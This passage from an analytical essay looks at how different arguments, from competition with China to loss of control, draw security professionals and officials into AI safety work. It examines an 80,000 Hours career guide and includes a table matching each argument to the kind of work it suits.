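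The guide therefore puts human enemies first and loss of control second, much as Kelly's talk did. It requires readers to accept fewer claims than most arguments made to officials do. It says that most roles require little or no prior knowledge of AI and that the work "may not be so different from other security work". A network defender who has never thought about misaligned AI could apply immediately. The guide also says that people with security experience are scarce in the field, that they can learn the AI they need much faster than an AI researcher could learn security, and that a security clearance would help.

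It also lists drawbacks. Colleagues may have no security background, so a newcomer might get little useful feedback, and AI changes so quickly that the work can soon become obsolete. It says salaries can be competitive even at nonprofits, though government pays less. Coefficient Giving offers grants to people changing careers, which removes a financial obstacle for some officials.

Recruits' beliefs do matter in the guide, which lists a focus on catastrophic risks as helpful. The guide's reason is that many people already work on the modest harms of current models and far fewer on the worst cases. But this focus comes last in a short list of extras, after the ability to work in the United States and to get a security clearance.

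### What each argument recruits people to do

An argument can persuade someone to join the field but not to do the work the recruiter wanted. The following matches between arguments and jobs draw on the five accounts and on the jobs that 80,000 Hours describes, but they are partly guesswork.

| Argument | Work it suits | What a recruiter worried about loss of control would get |
|---|---|---|
| Competition with China | Export controls, guarding models, faster military adoption | Better-guarded models, but also AI in use sooner |
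| Biological and chemical weapons | Testing what models know | Skilled testers, who may never ask what goals a model has |
| Cyberattack | Repairing software, securing AI companies | People who could also learn to contain an AI system |
| Nuclear comparisons | Arms control, verification | The skills that a treaty on AI would need |
| Loss of control | Monitoring models, listing warning signs | The intended work, but few government offices that do it |

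From this point of view, competition with China is the argument most likely to produce the wrong recruits. Beall's May 2025 talk shows how this could happen even when the speaker fears superintelligence. He wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI in days instead of months, and he wanted research on making AI do what people intend, with funding to match the Manhattan Project's. A Pentagon official who agreed with both requests could start on faster adoption right away, and Hegseth had ordered it by January 2026. The research would have to wait for Congress to fund it.

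Danzig told ChinaTalk that the Defense Department always has wonderful capabilities on the horizon, and said "I'm for now". Officials he persuaded would probably learn about AI, get to know the companies and put the technology to use. An AI safety researcher who hoped they would come away worried about superintelligence might be disappointed.

Recruits' work can turn out differently than they expected. A cryptographer who joins an AI company to keep Chinese spies out could later use the same skills to help Washington and Beijing verify a limit on both countries' AI. 80,000 Hours clearly has both jobs in mind, but a recruit who joined to stop spies might refuse to work on verification.

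The work can also change what people believe. Carson was first worried broadly about technology's effects on society, and his organization works on both harm to children and loss of control. By January 2026, after about eight months of doing the job full time, he increasingly saw the two as connected, Roll Call reported. He argued that AI that weakens people's thinking and their democratic institutions would leave a country less able to deal with misaligned AI.
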